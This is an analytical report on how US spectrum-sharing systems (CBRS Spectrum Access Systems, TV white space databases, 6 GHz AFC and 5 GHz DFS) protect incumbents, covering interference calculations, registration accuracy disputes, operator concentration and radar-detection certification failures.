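Suppose signals from ten CBRS stations each arrive at a satellite ground station at exactly the cap on combined power, −129 dBm per megahertz. Each signal then carries about 1.26 × 10⁻¹³ milliwatts per megahertz. Ten of them carry 1.26 × 10⁻¹² milliwatts, or −119 dBm. In general, $n$ equal signals of strength $P$ add up to

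$$P_{\text{total}} = P + 10\log_{10} n$$

Ten stations that would each comply alone therefore exceed the cap together by 10 dB, a factor of ten. To comply as a group, each station's signal would have to arrive at −139 dBm, or at −149 dBm if there were a hundred stations.

No station has the data about other stations that it needs to calculate its own share. A regulator could instead give every station a fixed limit, set low enough for the largest number of stations it expects in any one area. That would waste capacity wherever there are fewer stations, and would still fail if there were more than expected.

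The SAS estimates each station's contribution from its registration data. If $P_i$ is the power of station $i$ in milliwatts and $G_i$ is the fraction of it that reaches the protected receiver, the SAS has to keep

$$\sum_i G_i P_i \le I_{\max}$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the cap. The fractions come from a model of how signals spread, not from a meter at the receiver, so a wrong location or a poor model makes the total wrong as well. Part 96 applies similar caps elsewhere. For instance, the combined signal from other users may not exceed −80 dBm per 10 megahertz at any point in a priority licensee's protected area. The licensees affected can agree on a different number and give it to the SAS to apply.

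The total must also include the customers of rival SAS operators. If two operators each let their own customers fill the cap, the ground station would receive twice the permitted power, an excess of 3 dB. Part 96 therefore requires operators to share the data they need to coordinate and to define the protected areas of priority licensees consistently. For radar, the standards institute NIST created a reference model, and NTIA tested the commercial systems before approval.

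Many of the delays described above occur because the operators coordinate overnight. During the day, Google's SAS approves new grants only if they fit within an interference budget. A request that exceeds the budget has to wait for the overnight calculation, even if the operators' combined data would show that there is room for it.

### White space databases and AFC

The older white space databases do much less. A database sends each device a list of free TV channels, including any changes scheduled over the next 48 hours, such as a wireless microphone booking. The device may transmit only on the listed channels, as eCFR's *White space database* specifies, but it chooses among them. To keep the rules simple, the FCC has rejected proposals to make devices report their choice. Without that information, a database cannot add up the interference on a channel, so it relies on minimum distances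 between each device and the stations it might disturb.

White space rules also had to accommodate news crews and others who need a microphone channel at short notice. In 2015 the FCC required databases to alert devices when someone registered a microphone on a vacant channel. After companies objected that this was too burdensome, the FCC waived the requirement, then replaced it in 2022 with hourly checks by the devices. The FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Device Operations in the Television Bands* (2023, FCC 23-24) extended the hourly check to mobile devices. A device that cannot reach the database must stop transmitting within 120 minutes of its last successful contact. Shure, a microphone maker, wanted a grace period of ten minutes after a missed check instead of sixty. The FCC replied that microphone users would have other channels available in the meantime.

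The same order let narrowband devices, such as battery-powered sensors, continue to check the database once a day. Microsoft had argued that hourly contact would drain their batteries, and these devices may transmit for only 36 seconds an hour. But the FCC abolished the extra time that had let a device that missed its daily check continue until 11:59 p.m. the next day. Shure had calculated that a device could run for almost 48 hours without contact under that rule.

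The FCC's 2020 rules for Automated Frequency Coordination (AFC) at 6 GHz require an access point to contact its AFC system at least once a day. If it cannot, it may keep transmitting until 11:59 p.m. the following day. The FCC later withdrew the same allowance from narrowband white space devices. Less frequent checks are easier to justify at 6 GHz because microwave links do not appear without warning, as a ship's radar does.

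| Service and device | Routine contact | When a device without contact must stop |
|---|---|---|
| SAS, near radar areas | Every few minutes | About 5 minutes after the last approval |
| SAS, elsewhere | Every 30 minutes at Google | After about 6 hours at Google; NTIA accepts 24 hours |
| White space, most devices | Hourly | 120 minutes after the last contact |
| White space, narrowband | Daily | After 24 hours |
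| AFC access points | Daily | 11:59 p.m. the following day |

### How well the systems have worked

CBRS had 400,403 active stations on 1 July 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021, and two-thirds of them were in rural areas (Boulware and Romaniello, 2024, *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*). Growth has slowed since then. An industry report put the number at more than 442,000 in June 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*).

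NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* reports that the counts for 2021 to 2024 came from the SAS operators' own records of registrations and grants. These records measure how much people use the band, but not how often a SAS wrongly refused a request or how often a station with permission interfered with a radar.

There is better evidence that the early system protected radars more than necessary. According to the *CBRS 2.0 FAQ* from New America, a think tank that supports spectrum sharing, the original model assumed that stations always transmitted at maximum power. In 2024 the industry and federal agencies, including the Defense Department, agreed to use typical activity instead. They also began to account for buildings and foliage, which weaken signals, and chose less cautious statistics for how far signals travel. RCR Wireless' *CBRS sharing system to be tweaked, enable more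 uninterrupted spectrum access* reported that the protection areas would shrink and fewer grants would face suspension when a radar appeared.

The effect was large because so many stations were close to the coast. In January 2023, 45 percent of stations were in counties that overlapped with protection areas. The FCC and NTIA estimated that the changes would give 72 million people access to the band with little or no interruption (Communications Daily, *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users*, 2024). The OnGo Alliance (2025) puts the improvement in "availability & stability" at 60 to 80 percent, but it is a lobby group that promotes CBRS, so its figure deserves less weight than the agencies' estimate. Many of the earlier suspensions were unnecessary under the new assumptions. The software had correctly applied a model that was too cautious.

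The 2024 agreement is also indirect evidence that CBRS has not been disrupting the Defense Department's radars, because the department would have been unlikely to accept the new model if it had. RCR Wireless quotes "higher confidence through experience" as one reason for the new model. This evidence is weaker than a published record of complaints and investigations, because a radar crew may notice a disturbance without being able to trace it.

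There has been a similar dispute over how cautious white space databases need to be. Microsoft and others wanted a model that accounts for hills and valleys, which would free more channels. Broadcasters feared interference to television reception. In 2023 the FCC decided to keep the simpler model, which it said had "worked reliably to prevent interference". But every white space device certified at the time was fixed, so the rules for portable and mobile devices had not yet been tested in practice.

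Failing closed can stop commercial service when a sensor breaks, even if no radar is present, because a SAS may authorize stations near the coast only in line with information from an approved sensor network. In May 2023, days after a typhoon hit Guam, FCC officials kept service going by giving the SAS operator Federated Wireless an emergency waiver of the detection rules for the protection areas around the island. The FCC (2023) modified the waiver the following month at the company's request.

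### A 2026 simulation of automated enforcement

A SAS gives a suspended station little information about the calculation behind the decision. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, September 2026) presents a prototype, SPECTRA-GOV, that keeps fuller records. For each pair of operator and incumbent, it records how much interference the operator contributed, the total interference, the limit in force, and whether the operator would have complied alone. The last item matters because, under a combined cap, a system may have to suspend an operator whose own signal was within the limit.

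The simulation protects five incumbents, among them two Indian weather radars and a GPS service at Heathrow airport. The prototype adds up the interference at each one. If the total exceeds the limit minus a safety margin, it suspends the largest contributors first, until the rest comply. The simulation covered seven classes of situation, with 10,000 random scenarios in each:

- With no overlap in frequency, the rate of protection was 100 percent by construction.
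- In five classes with varying degrees of overlap, it was between 99.47 and 99.92 percent.
- With one hostile transmitter that covered the incumbent's whole band from within about 2 kilometres, it fell to 90 percent.

These rates appear to show how often a scenario stayed within the limits before the prototype suspended any operators. In a separate test with strong overlap, suspending the largest contributors raised protection to 100 percent and left 89.43 percent of operators still transmitting. A cruder policy, which denies everyone access whenever the total is too high, scored 99.91 percent for protection and 99.53 percent for access. Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri conclude that regulators face a trade-off between protection and access.

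The numbers do not support that conclusion. When the simulation tightened the limits to a tenth of their normal value, the cruder policy shut out every operator and still scored zero for protection. The score should have been 100 percent, because there is no interference when nobody transmits. The score probably counted violations that the policy would have prevented. Oddly, suspending a few operators also left fewer on the air than suspending all of them. The selective policy probably also excludes operators by location, since its access rate stayed at 90.95 percent while the limits varied from a quarter to three times their normal value.

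Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri acknowledge other limitations. Their model of signal propagation is simplified, and their interference limits are reference values, not measurements of what real radars tolerate. They do not claim that suspending the largest contributors first is fair or optimal, or that the idea is new. A check took an average of 0.028 milliseconds with one operator and 1.682 with 500, but these times cover only computation within one program and exclude network delays, outside databases and human decisions. The tests also left out conflicting rules from different authorities and rules that expire. The record-keeping is therefore the most useful part of the work for regulators, and the protection rates are little evidence of how well the system would work in real bands.

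### Depending on a few operators

The FCC wanted several companies to compete as SAS operators. It authorizes each operator for a five-year term, lets operators charge reasonable fees, and can order them to change those fees. Many companies also wanted to run AFC systems, and the FCC (2024) lists 14 applications from the autumn of 2021. In CBRS, however, most of the business has gone to Federated Wireless. It handled 75 percent of stations in September 2025 and 83 percent by June 2026, according to the reports that Neenan cites. Neenan later put its June 2026 share at about 85 percent.

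Google's exit on 10 June 2027 will leave five authorized operators. Michael Calabrese of New America, who worked with Google on the original CBRS proposal, told Neenan that the company must have known from the start that the business "would not be very profitable", especially with several competitors. An operator has to pay for the same calculations and coordination however few customers it has, which favours large operators. Google described the closure only as part of a regular review of its products.

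Customers have a year to move. Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement* instructs them to choose another operator, export their data, register their stations with the new SAS and check that the old registrations are gone. Near the coast, if the new SAS treats a transferred station's grants as new, they go on the move list for the first day, and the station will lose service if a radar appears. Federated stands to gain these customers, but its warning that a surge of late requests could disrupt rural broadband and industrial networks is plausible.

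The concentration also increases the damage a single outage could do. On the June 2026 figures, a failure at Federated would affect roughly 370,000 stations. Those near radar areas would have to stop within about five minutes, while those inland could continue for as long as their last permission allowed, up to 24 hours. Competitors could not take over immediately, because each station would first have to register with one of them. Longer permissions would give engineers more time to restore the service, but would also let disconnected stations transmit for longer after a SAS had withdrawn permission.

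Google's coastal sensor network is closing too, since the company promises to run it only until the same date in June 2027. The FCC had already asked in 2024 whether to change its procedures for sensors because of "potential effects on competition and the marketplace" (Communications Daily, 2024). By June 2026 it had not amended the sensor rules in Part 96.

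## How the database learns where and what a device is

Because a SAS or a white space database works from registered details, a wrong entry can lead to a wrong permission even if the software works perfectly. Suppose a station is 5 kilometres from a protected receiver but its registration puts it 50 kilometres away. If signals weaken with distance raised to the power $\alpha$, the database underestimates the interference by

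$$10\,\alpha\,\log_{10}\frac{d_{\text{registered}}}{d_{\text{true}}}\ \text{dB}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ that is 20 dB, so the estimate includes only a hundredth of the station's real contribution. The rules for both bands generally tolerate an error of 50 metres, which at a distance of 5 kilometres changes the estimate by only about 2 percent.

The table lists the main facts a database needs. Few of them are easy to check from a distance.

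| Fact | Who supplies it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The device, or an installer | The database can reject impossible places; otherwise someone has to visit |
| Antenna height and direction | Usually an installer or the operator | Someone on site |
| Model of device | The device or its installer, as an FCC identification number | The database, against the FCC's list |
| Owner or operator | The owner, the operator or an installer | The database, by sending an e-mail or telephoning |
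| TV stations | The FCC's licensing records | The stations themselves, if they can see the database's results |
| Satellite ground stations | Their licensees, who register every year | The FCC, against its licences |
| Radars at sea | Coastal sensors | The FCC, when it approves the sensors |

### What broadcasters found in the white space records

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade association for US radio and television stations, examined the public registrations of white space devices on ten dates between May 2014 and February 2015. A sworn declaration by Bruce Franca, a NAB vice president and former head of the FCC's engineering office, adds an eleventh date in March 2015. NAB's *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) reported missing or false information in "all nine of the required fields", but it lists only eight: the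 FCC identification number, serial number, coordinates, owner, contact person, and that person's address, e-mail and telephone number.

Many entries were obviously invented. The listed owner of some devices was "NoneNone", and one device had the serial number "Dan". The contact person for dozens of devices was "lin sun", the sample name in the software that came with them. At one point, more than 80 had "Meld test" as the contact person. Another device had an identification number that the FCC used to test its own equipment-approval software.

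The locations were more worrying, because the list of free channels depends on them. In the summary of its petition, NAB said that at various points more than a third of the fixed devices had "patently inaccurate" locations. In the body, it more cautiously called them obviously false or highly dubious. One device was supposedly 30 miles from Quito, Ecuador, and another was in the Atlantic about 500 miles off Cameroon. More than 20 were registered at the site of a large water tower in Peru, Indiana, yet all at a height of two metres.

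NAB suggested that users might be hiding their locations, trying to get more channels, or being lazy. The two foreign locations may instead come from software that stored a blank coordinate as zero. The point where latitude and longitude are both zero is in that part of the Atlantic. Quito is almost on the equator, at roughly the same longitude as central Virginia, so a device there with a blank latitude would appear to be near Quito.

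Franca used online maps to check only the coordinates that seemed questionable. That method finds absurd locations but would probably miss a deliberate cheat, who would do better to pick a believable address in a nearby area with more free channels. The review could therefore have missed the most harmful false entries while counting harmless ones.

An error in a fixed device's location could also affect portable devices, because some of them get their channel list from a fixed device instead of from the database. In practice, all the registered devices were fixed, and there were only about 550 nationwide. The exact total was uncertain because on 10 March 2015 two databases listed 558 devices and a third listed 621, although the operators had to synchronize their records every day.

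### Test entries or real radios?

The Wireless Innovation Alliance, an industry group, replied that the suspicious records were test entries that did not correspond to actual radios, and that no broadcaster had been harmed. The group argued that such tests check whether equipment communicates correctly with the database, according to the Benton Institute's *Wireless Stakeholders Defend Against Alleged TV White Spaces Database Flaws*. Google and Microsoft gave similar explanations, and an association of wireless internet providers added that many devices at one address might indicate a factory or test site.

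This probably accounts for a good part of the list. Meld Technology made white space devices, for example, so "Meld test" was very likely a test entry. But NAB's *Reply of the National Association of Broadcasters to Oppositions to Its Petition* (2015) pointed out that the companies were guessing too, since Microsoft had written only that the entries "likely are not errors at all". If the people who ran the databases and built the devices couldn't identify their own test entries among a few hundred records, they would have had little chance of doing so among a million.

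The FCC had the operators delete over 60 registrations, more than a tenth of the total. Two months after the petition, the database still listed one device in the middle of Lake Michigan. NAB thought the location was as likely to be a typing error as a deliberate falsehood. There was also a new registration under the name "John Doe", with the e-mail address jd@example.com and a location in a field on the border between Kansas and Oklahoma. NAB conceded that nobody could know whether this entry was a test, but it showed that the system still accepted such entries.

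Google argued that fictitious names and serial numbers had "no operational significance". They don't affect the calculation of free channels, but they make it harder for the FCC or a broadcaster to find whoever is causing interference and get the device switched off.

The two sides disagreed less about harm than their language suggests. NAB wrote in its petition that the harms it foresaw "have yet to materialize on a broad scale". The petition shows that the registration process accepted nonsense, but it identifies no case of interference that resulted. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because so few devices were on the air. Some interference could also have gone unreported, since, as NAB pointed out, a viewer who loses a channel will switch to another rather than investigate.

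### Replacing the installer with a receiver

The FCC had expected better data because it required a "professional installer" to enter the coordinates of any fixed device that couldn't determine its own. It had in mind someone with experience with radio equipment who charged a fee, but it never set qualifications. At least one manufacturer put its professional installer's manual online for anyone to download. NAB asked what penalty an installer would face for a false entry, since installers held no FCC licence and didn't necessarily operate the equipment.

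NAB wanted every fixed device to find its position automatically, using GPS or something similar. Manufacturers objected that this would cost about $50 per device at current sales volumes and at least $125,000 per company for redesign. They also said GPS was unreliable indoors. But the devices sold for $1,000 to $5,000, so $50 would have added only 1 to 5 percent to the price.

The manufacturers soon changed their position. In July 2015, four of them joined NAB in recommending that every device either determine its location automatically or be controlled by a device that does. According to TV Tech's *NAB and White Space Device Makers Agree on Geolocation*, the four accounted for more than 95 percent of registered devices. NAB later said the FCC had helped broker the compromise.

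The FCC based much of its February 2016 proposal (Federal Register, 2016) on that agreement. For indoor devices, NAB and the manufacturers suggested that an installer could take a low-power device outside, let it record its position, then carry it in and register it within 30 minutes. A van on a highway can cover 30 miles in that time, and the FCC asked whether the limit was short enough to stop people from moving a device to "a faraway place".

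In November 2016, NAB complained that FCC staff expected no decision until the next administration, according to TV Tech's *NAB Urges FCC to Act on White Space Geolocation*. The FCC did not decide until March 2019, when its *Unlicensed White Space Devices* abolished the installer option and required every new fixed device to determine its own coordinates and send them to the database. A device must check its position at least once a day while in operation and register again if it has moved more than 50 metres.

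If a device can't get GPS, as in the middle of a large building, it may get its coordinates from an external receiver. The connection must be secure enough that the device accepts data only from a receiver approved for use with it. NAB wanted this connection to be a cable. The FCC sided with Microsoft and allowed a wireless one, according to Next TV's *FCC Resolves White Spaces Issues*.

Installers can still type in the antenna's height. The FCC explained that GPS measures height less accurately than horizontal position, and that the GPS receiver may sit well below the antenna. An inaccurate automatic reading could fall outside the permitted range and wrongly shut a device down. Small errors in height often make no difference, because the required distance from TV stations is the same across a range of heights.

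The FCC was less strict about the contact details. In 2016 it proposed that databases withhold service until the contact person confirmed the e-mail address and telephone number. It dropped the proposal in 2019 as too burdensome, saying that the databases already rejected clearly wrong entries. Instead it made the device's operator responsible for the accuracy of the registration, because the operator is the one who can switch the device off. This helps only if the registration can be used to find the operator, and databases could still accept a plausible false name with a working but unrelated telephone number.

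Owners of older devices could keep using them indefinitely without automatic location. The FCC considered these devices too few to be a serious risk. To clear out abandoned entries, the white space rules of the FCC (2015) require databases to remove fixed devices that have not requested channels in three months.

### When the database has the wrong TV stations

Automatic location does not help if the database has incorrect information about the incumbents. A database run by Nominet, a British company, had this problem in 2018. The FCC's engineering office designated Nominet in June and required a 45-day public trial before any real device could use the system. NAB found three problems during the trial, Nominet said it had fixed them, and the office gave final approval on 19 September.

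A month later NAB asked the FCC to reconsider. NAB had found incorrect channel information for hundreds of TV stations. At more than three-quarters of the 26 locations it checked, the database offered at least one channel that should not have been available. More accurate device coordinates would not have corrected these lists.

Nominet agreed that there were discrepancies and said it had corrected them on 24 October, five days after NAB filed its petition. According to Kurz in *FCC Must Perform Comprehensive Review of TV White Space Database, Says NAB*, NAB replied that Nominet had already claimed in August to have "addressed each technical issue", and that at least 200 full-power stations had the wrong channels even after that. NAB still wanted the FCC to review the database and re-examine how it approves database operators.

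The FCC rejected the petition in January 2022. Its ruling, in the Federal Register's *Unlicensed Operations in the Television Bands, Repurposed 600 MHz Band*, gives two causes. The FCC had moved its station records to a new licensing system with a more complicated structure, and Nominet was the first operator that had to extract data from it. FCC engineers had worked with Nominet to test the new extraction software on a trial database, but Nominet apparently left some of the updates out of the version it released for commercial use.

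The FCC concluded that the errors did not reveal a "fundamental deficiency" in Nominet. By then the dispute mattered little in practice, because Nominet had transferred the database to RED Technologies in 2020. Eggerton notes in *FCC Denies NAB Petition to Revoke White Spaces Certification* that NAB stopped pressing the matter after the sale.

The decision not to punish Nominet seems reasonable, since it corrected the errors quickly and the ruling mentions no actual interference. The ruling is less convincing about the approval process. The engineers' tests had limited value if the company then released different software, and testing with actual white space devices, as NAB suggested, might have caught the difference. Instead, NAB discovered the problem. It had a strong reason to look, since it represents the stations that the database is supposed to protect.

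### Certified installers in CBRS

The CBRS rules date from 2015, the year of NAB's petition, and they kept professional installation. Part 96 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows lower-power stations, which may use up to 1 watt per 10 megahertz, to register without an installer if they can find their own position to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. Higher-power stations, which may use up to 50 watts and operate only outdoors, must have a professional installer. A lower-power station must also have one if it is outdoors and its antenna is more than 6 metres above the average terrain.

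The vertical requirement is demanding for GPS, given what the FCC later said about GPS and height. An installer can use a tape measure or a building plan instead. Installers also supply facts that a positioning receiver cannot, such as the antenna's gain, beam width, direction and downward tilt.

CBRS installers need a qualification, which white space installers did not. The Wireless Innovation Forum (WInnForum) accredits the training programmes. Its *SSC Abbreviations and Definitions* (2019) defines a certified professional installer as someone who has passed an objective test and whose certification is still valid. The accrediting body must be independent of those who run the programmes, but a network operator, an equipment maker or a SAS operator may run one. A company that wants a station on the air may therefore have trained and examined the person who installs it.

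The installer then has to sign the data. Google Cloud's *Validate CPI identity* describes how this works in Google's SAS. The SAS sends the installer a token, the installer signs it with a private cryptographic key and sends it back, and the SAS checks the signature. The software should let the installer sign off a station's configuration only after this check. Google Cloud's *Validate CPI certification* adds that installers must repeat the identity check periodically.

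A signature makes it hard to hide who is responsible for an entry, but it doesn't guarantee that the entry is correct. Even a careful installer can misread a compass, and the data may go out of date if someone later moves the antenna without registering the change.

The other CBRS safeguards have limits too. The SAS's check of FCC identification numbers should stop invented numbers, but someone could copy a valid one because it identifies a model, not an individual device. Encrypting the link does not stop a device from reporting a false location.

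It is hard to establish how accurate the records are, because statistics on CBRS, such as those from NTIA, come mainly from the records themselves. Muller (2024), in a presentation for RED Technologies, likewise used the data that SAS operators exchange, which include each station's coordinates, height, antenna direction and whether it is indoors. These statistics cannot reveal whether a station is actually at its registered location. No published survey seems to compare a sample of CBRS registrations with the equipment on site.

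Outsiders cannot easily check CBRS registrations the way NAB checked those for white spaces. The white space rules made registrations public, but a SAS operator may publicly disclose a station's registration only with the registrant's permission. Rival SAS operators do receive the data they need for coordination. A SAS operator must also respond promptly when the FCC or anyone else reports an inaccuracy, but few people can notice one. Confidentiality may well be justified for commercial networks, but it makes the absence of a CBRS scandal like the one in 2015 poor evidence that CBRS records are more accurate than the white space records were.

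### Asserted, vouched-for and measured facts

The reason to believe a database entry depends on whether it was asserted, vouched for, or measured. An asserted fact has no support beyond the report of the device or the person who registered it. An identifiable person accepts responsibility for a vouched-for fact and has something to lose if it is false. A measured fact comes from an instrument.

| Basis | Example | Why believe it | How it can still be wrong |
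|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Contact name of a white space device | It looks plausible or matches a list | Someone made it up or copied it |
| Vouched for | Direction of a CBRS antenna | A certified installer signed it | The installer made a mistake, or the antenna has moved |
| Measured | GPS position; radar signal | Someone tested the type of instrument | Reception was poor, or someone altered the instrument |

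A white space device measures its own position, but the database receives only a message from equipment that belongs to the person who wants the channel. The measurement is more trustworthy than a typed coordinate only if the owner hasn't altered the device. The CBRS radar sensors are harder to tamper with because the owner of a base station normally has no access to them.

Holding someone responsible for a registration also requires being able to find them. The 2019 white space rules make the operator responsible, but without a check on the operator's identity, the registration may be only an unverified claim. CBRS does better because it ties the installer's name to a certificate. Sensors on a device also cannot determine some facts, such as who owns the device or whether a news crew will need a channel tomorrow.

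Regulators can also decide not to use information they cannot trust. In 2019 the FCC refused to let white space databases consider which way an antenna points, partly because doing so would have required a way to ensure that devices reported the direction correctly. It also turned down Microsoft's request to let indoor devices use 40 milliwatts with antennas that radiate in all directions. White space devices don't tell the database whether they are indoors, so the database could not have kept outdoor devices from using the same allowance. These decisions protect TV reception but also block some harmless transmissions. CBRS records both antenna direction and whether a device is indoors, which lets a SAS make a more precise estimate but also gives it more entries that could be wrong.

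CBRS stations could also help check one another's registered locations. Part 96 requires them to report the strength of the signals they receive if the SAS instructs them to. A SAS could in principle compare these reports with its predictions, though the rule does not mention using them to verify locations. The station at the start of this section, registered as 50 kilometres from the protected receiver but really 5 kilometres away, would produce a signal about a hundred times stronger than its registration implies at a CBRS station near that receiver. Hills and buildings can also cause large differences, so a mismatch would justify an inspection but would not prove that the entry is false.

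## Testing and certifying devices before sale

Before a SAS registers a station, it checks the station's FCC identification number, which means that a laboratory tested a sample of that model and the sample passed. The number does not prove that a particular installed unit still works like the sample, or that the test resembled the conditions at its site. Dynamic frequency selection (DFS) at 5 GHz is the best-documented case of certified devices that failed in both ways.

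### How a model gets its certificate

In the US, the manufacturer arranges and pays for the tests. An accredited laboratory tests a sample device using the FCC's published procedures. A Telecommunication Certification Body, usually a private company that the FCC recognizes for this work, then reviews the results and issues the certificate. For most radios, the tests measure properties such as power, frequency and leakage outside the channel.

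The FCC handles unfamiliar technologies itself at first. According to Sanders and colleagues, it let outside bodies certify DFS devices only once it was confident that they understood the procedure.

Under the FCC's equipment rules, a manufacturer may change a certified device without filing anything if the change does not worsen its measured performance. If the change worsens performance but keeps it within the limits, the manufacturer must file new measurements and wait for approval. Raising the maximum power or redesigning the circuits that set the frequency requires a new certificate. For models certified as software-defined radios, the manufacturer must also file any software change that takes the frequency range, type of signal or power beyond what the FCC approved.

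Sanders and colleagues report that a new amplifier or antenna led to fresh DFS tests, but that updates to a device's built-in software, or firmware, generally did not.

### What a DFS device has to do

In a DFS network, the access point listens for radar on behalf of all the devices connected to it. Putting detectors in those cheaper devices would have cost too much. The sequence is as follows:

1. The access point listens to a channel in silence for at least 60 seconds before it transmits there.
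2. If it detects no radar, the network starts up, and the access point keeps listening in the gaps between its own transmissions.
3. If it detects a radar, the whole network must leave the channel within 10 seconds. During that time it may transmit for only 200 milliseconds, plus about 60 milliseconds spread over the rest of the period, which is enough to coordinate the move.
4. The network must stay off the channel for 30 minutes, and the access point must then listen for another 60 seconds before using it again.

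A radar signal counts if it reaches −62 dBm per megahertz, or −64 dBm for devices that radiate 200 milliwatts or more. Both levels are below a billionth of a watt.

The threshold has to protect the radar's receiver, although the access point can measure only the radar's transmitter. NTIA's engineers solved this by assuming that signals weaken equally in both directions. Let $P_R$ be the radar's transmitter power and $E$ the device's radiated power per megahertz, both in dBm. Let $G$ be the gain of the radar's antenna and $L$ the loss along the path, both in decibels. The device receives the radar at $P_R + G - L$, and the radar receives the device at $E + G - L$. If the radar can tolerate interference up to $I_{\max}$, the device must react by the time it receives

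$$T = I_{\max} + P_R - E$$

The antenna gain and the path loss cancel out, so the device does not need data on the radar's distance or pointing direction. A more powerful device needs a lower threshold, so the rules set two thresholds.

Airport weather radars transmit at about 84 dBm, or 250 kilowatts. In the worked example of Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2012), in *Case Study*, interference begins to spoil the radar's display at about −119 dBm per megahertz. A device that spreads one watt over 20 megahertz radiates 17 dBm per megahertz, so it would have to react at

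$$-119 + 84 - 17 = -52\ \text{dBm}$$

The −64 dBm rule therefore leaves a margin of 12 decibels, a factor of about 16. The calculation fails if a connected device on a hilltop has a clear view of the radar while its access point sits in a valley. Sanders and colleagues knew of no such case.

### Designing a test for unknown radars

For the test, government engineers created several families of artificial signals that spanned the range of pulses they expected in the band. They could not just replay the signals of existing radars, because some of those signals were secret and DFS was also supposed to protect future radars.

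In early trials in spring 2004, prototypes from three manufacturers failed to detect the test radar signals. Federal officials concluded that most of the detection software could recognize only the signals listed in the draft procedure, so they insisted on randomized signals, which the industry opposed. Manufacturers also tried to drop a requirement to detect long radar pulses and accepted it only after the Defense Department gave a classified briefing to staff with security clearances.

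NTIA spent about two engineer-years on the test equipment because nobody sold anything suitable. To check that a device could detect radar while carrying traffic, the testers streamed a video file through its network, sent radar-like pulses at the device, and measured how long it kept transmitting. They checked the procedure against real military radars in late 2005, and the FCC adopted it in June 2006.

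A device did not have to detect every burst of pulses. For the signal meant to represent airport weather radars, the pass mark was 60 percent of at least 30 attempts. This is less lax than it sounds, because a radar keeps transmitting. If a device detects each burst with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of detecting at least one of $n$ bursts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.6$, the chance of detecting the radar is 99 percent after five bursts. But if a device's software cannot recognize the radar's pulses, $p$ is zero and more time does not help.

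The weather-radar signal was also less varied than the early trials suggested it should be. Each burst had 18 pulses, always 1,428 microseconds apart. Real airport weather radars use about two dozen spacings, from 518 to 3,066 microseconds.

### Certified devices that missed the radar

The FCC certified the first DFS device in August 2006. By early 2009, DFS devices were interfering with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) airport weather radars, which warn of sudden wind shifts that can bring down an aircraft during take-off or landing. The worst case was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where internet providers had put 5 GHz links on hills and tall buildings. Engineers from NTIA and the FAA found interference in ten directions around the radar and attributed it to 5 GHz wireless devices in nine of them.

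Some operators had altered their equipment or imported uncertified models, but other devices appeared to be legal and correctly installed. In *Case Study*, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2010) describe a rooftop test of one certified model. The device listened for the required 60 seconds, detected nothing and began transmitting on the radar's frequency. It took three minutes to detect the radar in one trial and five in another. When the engineers turned its antenna away from the radar, it transmitted for 15 minutes without detecting anything before they switched it off.

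In the nine affected directions, the radar signal reached the device at least 40 decibels above the detection threshold, or 10,000 times the power needed. Another unit of the same model, tested indoors, detected the official test signal immediately every time. The team could not confirm that the two units ran the same firmware, so this comparison alone did not show that the test was at fault.

Laboratory tests later in 2009, reported in *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2011), gave clearer evidence. The researchers tested devices with both the official signal and imitations of the weather radar's real pulses, usually 30 times each. The table shows how often each device detected the signals.

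| Device | Official test signal | Real spacing, 518 µs | Real spacing, 838 or 898 µs | Real spacing, 3,066 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A, model 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maker A, model 3 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Maker A, model 4 | 100% | 0% | 66% | 43% |
| Maker A, model 4, revised firmware | 100% | 100% | 73% | 93% |
| Maker C, as supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maker C, new firmware | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
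| Maker F | 90% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Maker G | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Maker A's model 2 was the kind of device that had failed on the roof in San Juan. It detected the official signal perfectly but none of the imitations. Against a real weather radar in Oklahoma City, it detected one of the five pulse spacings the engineers tried.

Sanders and colleagues conclude that when a test is undemanding, manufacturers tend to build devices that meet only its requirements. Maker A's results fit that explanation, although they don't show whether its engineers tuned the software to the test or had no other signal to work with. Makers F and G faced the same official test, and their devices also detected the real pulses. Devices from two other makers passed informal versions of the same trials. The official test therefore allowed good design but could not distinguish good devices from bad ones,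 which also explains why the problem stayed hidden until several models were in use.

The test also fixed settings that owners could change. It had devices transmit 45 percent of the time and listen for the rest. Maker A's manual suggested transmitting 75 percent of the time as a typical setting. At that setting, model 2's detection of the official signal fell from 100 to 40 percent, so an owner who followed the manual would have had a certified device that could no longer pass the test. At 95 percent, the highest setting the device allowed, it detected nothing.

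### When an update breaks the detector

Maker C's device failed for a different reason. It had the same model number and FCC identification number as a device that had passed the FCC's tests, but its firmware was newer. Carroll and colleagues believe changes to the firmware introduced the fault. The FCC notified the maker, which supplied another update that restored detection.

NTIA and the FCC had already found a similar problem in 2008, in a certified product that no longer detected radar after a firmware change. The manufacturer had authorized the change but had not meant it to affect DFS. Manufacturers often issued updates, and their firmware engineers normally had no DFS test equipment to check them. Sanders and colleagues note that the FCC did not track software versions, so it could be difficult to establish how the firmware in use differed from the version that had passed.

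Testing every update would be costly, because a DFS certification involves hundreds of detection trials. It could also delay urgent repairs, including security fixes. But the alternative that Sanders and colleagues describe is to release an update and wait to see whether it interferes with a radar. In 2019 they still called the problem "an open question".

The manufacturer could partly address this by testing each firmware release against a short set of radar signals. Maker C's faulty firmware missed every signal, so a handful of trials would have exposed it. A short test would be less likely to catch a smaller decline, such as a fall in detection from 90 to 55 percent.

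Since 2014 the FCC has also required manufacturers of 5 GHz devices to prevent unauthorized people from changing the software in ways that make a device operate outside its approved limits. Manufacturers can, for example, have the device accept only firmware with a valid digital signature, and they must describe their method when they apply for certification. They must also prevent operators from turning off DFS, as some had done by selecting a foreign country in a menu. Part 96 has a similar software security requirement for CBRS stations.

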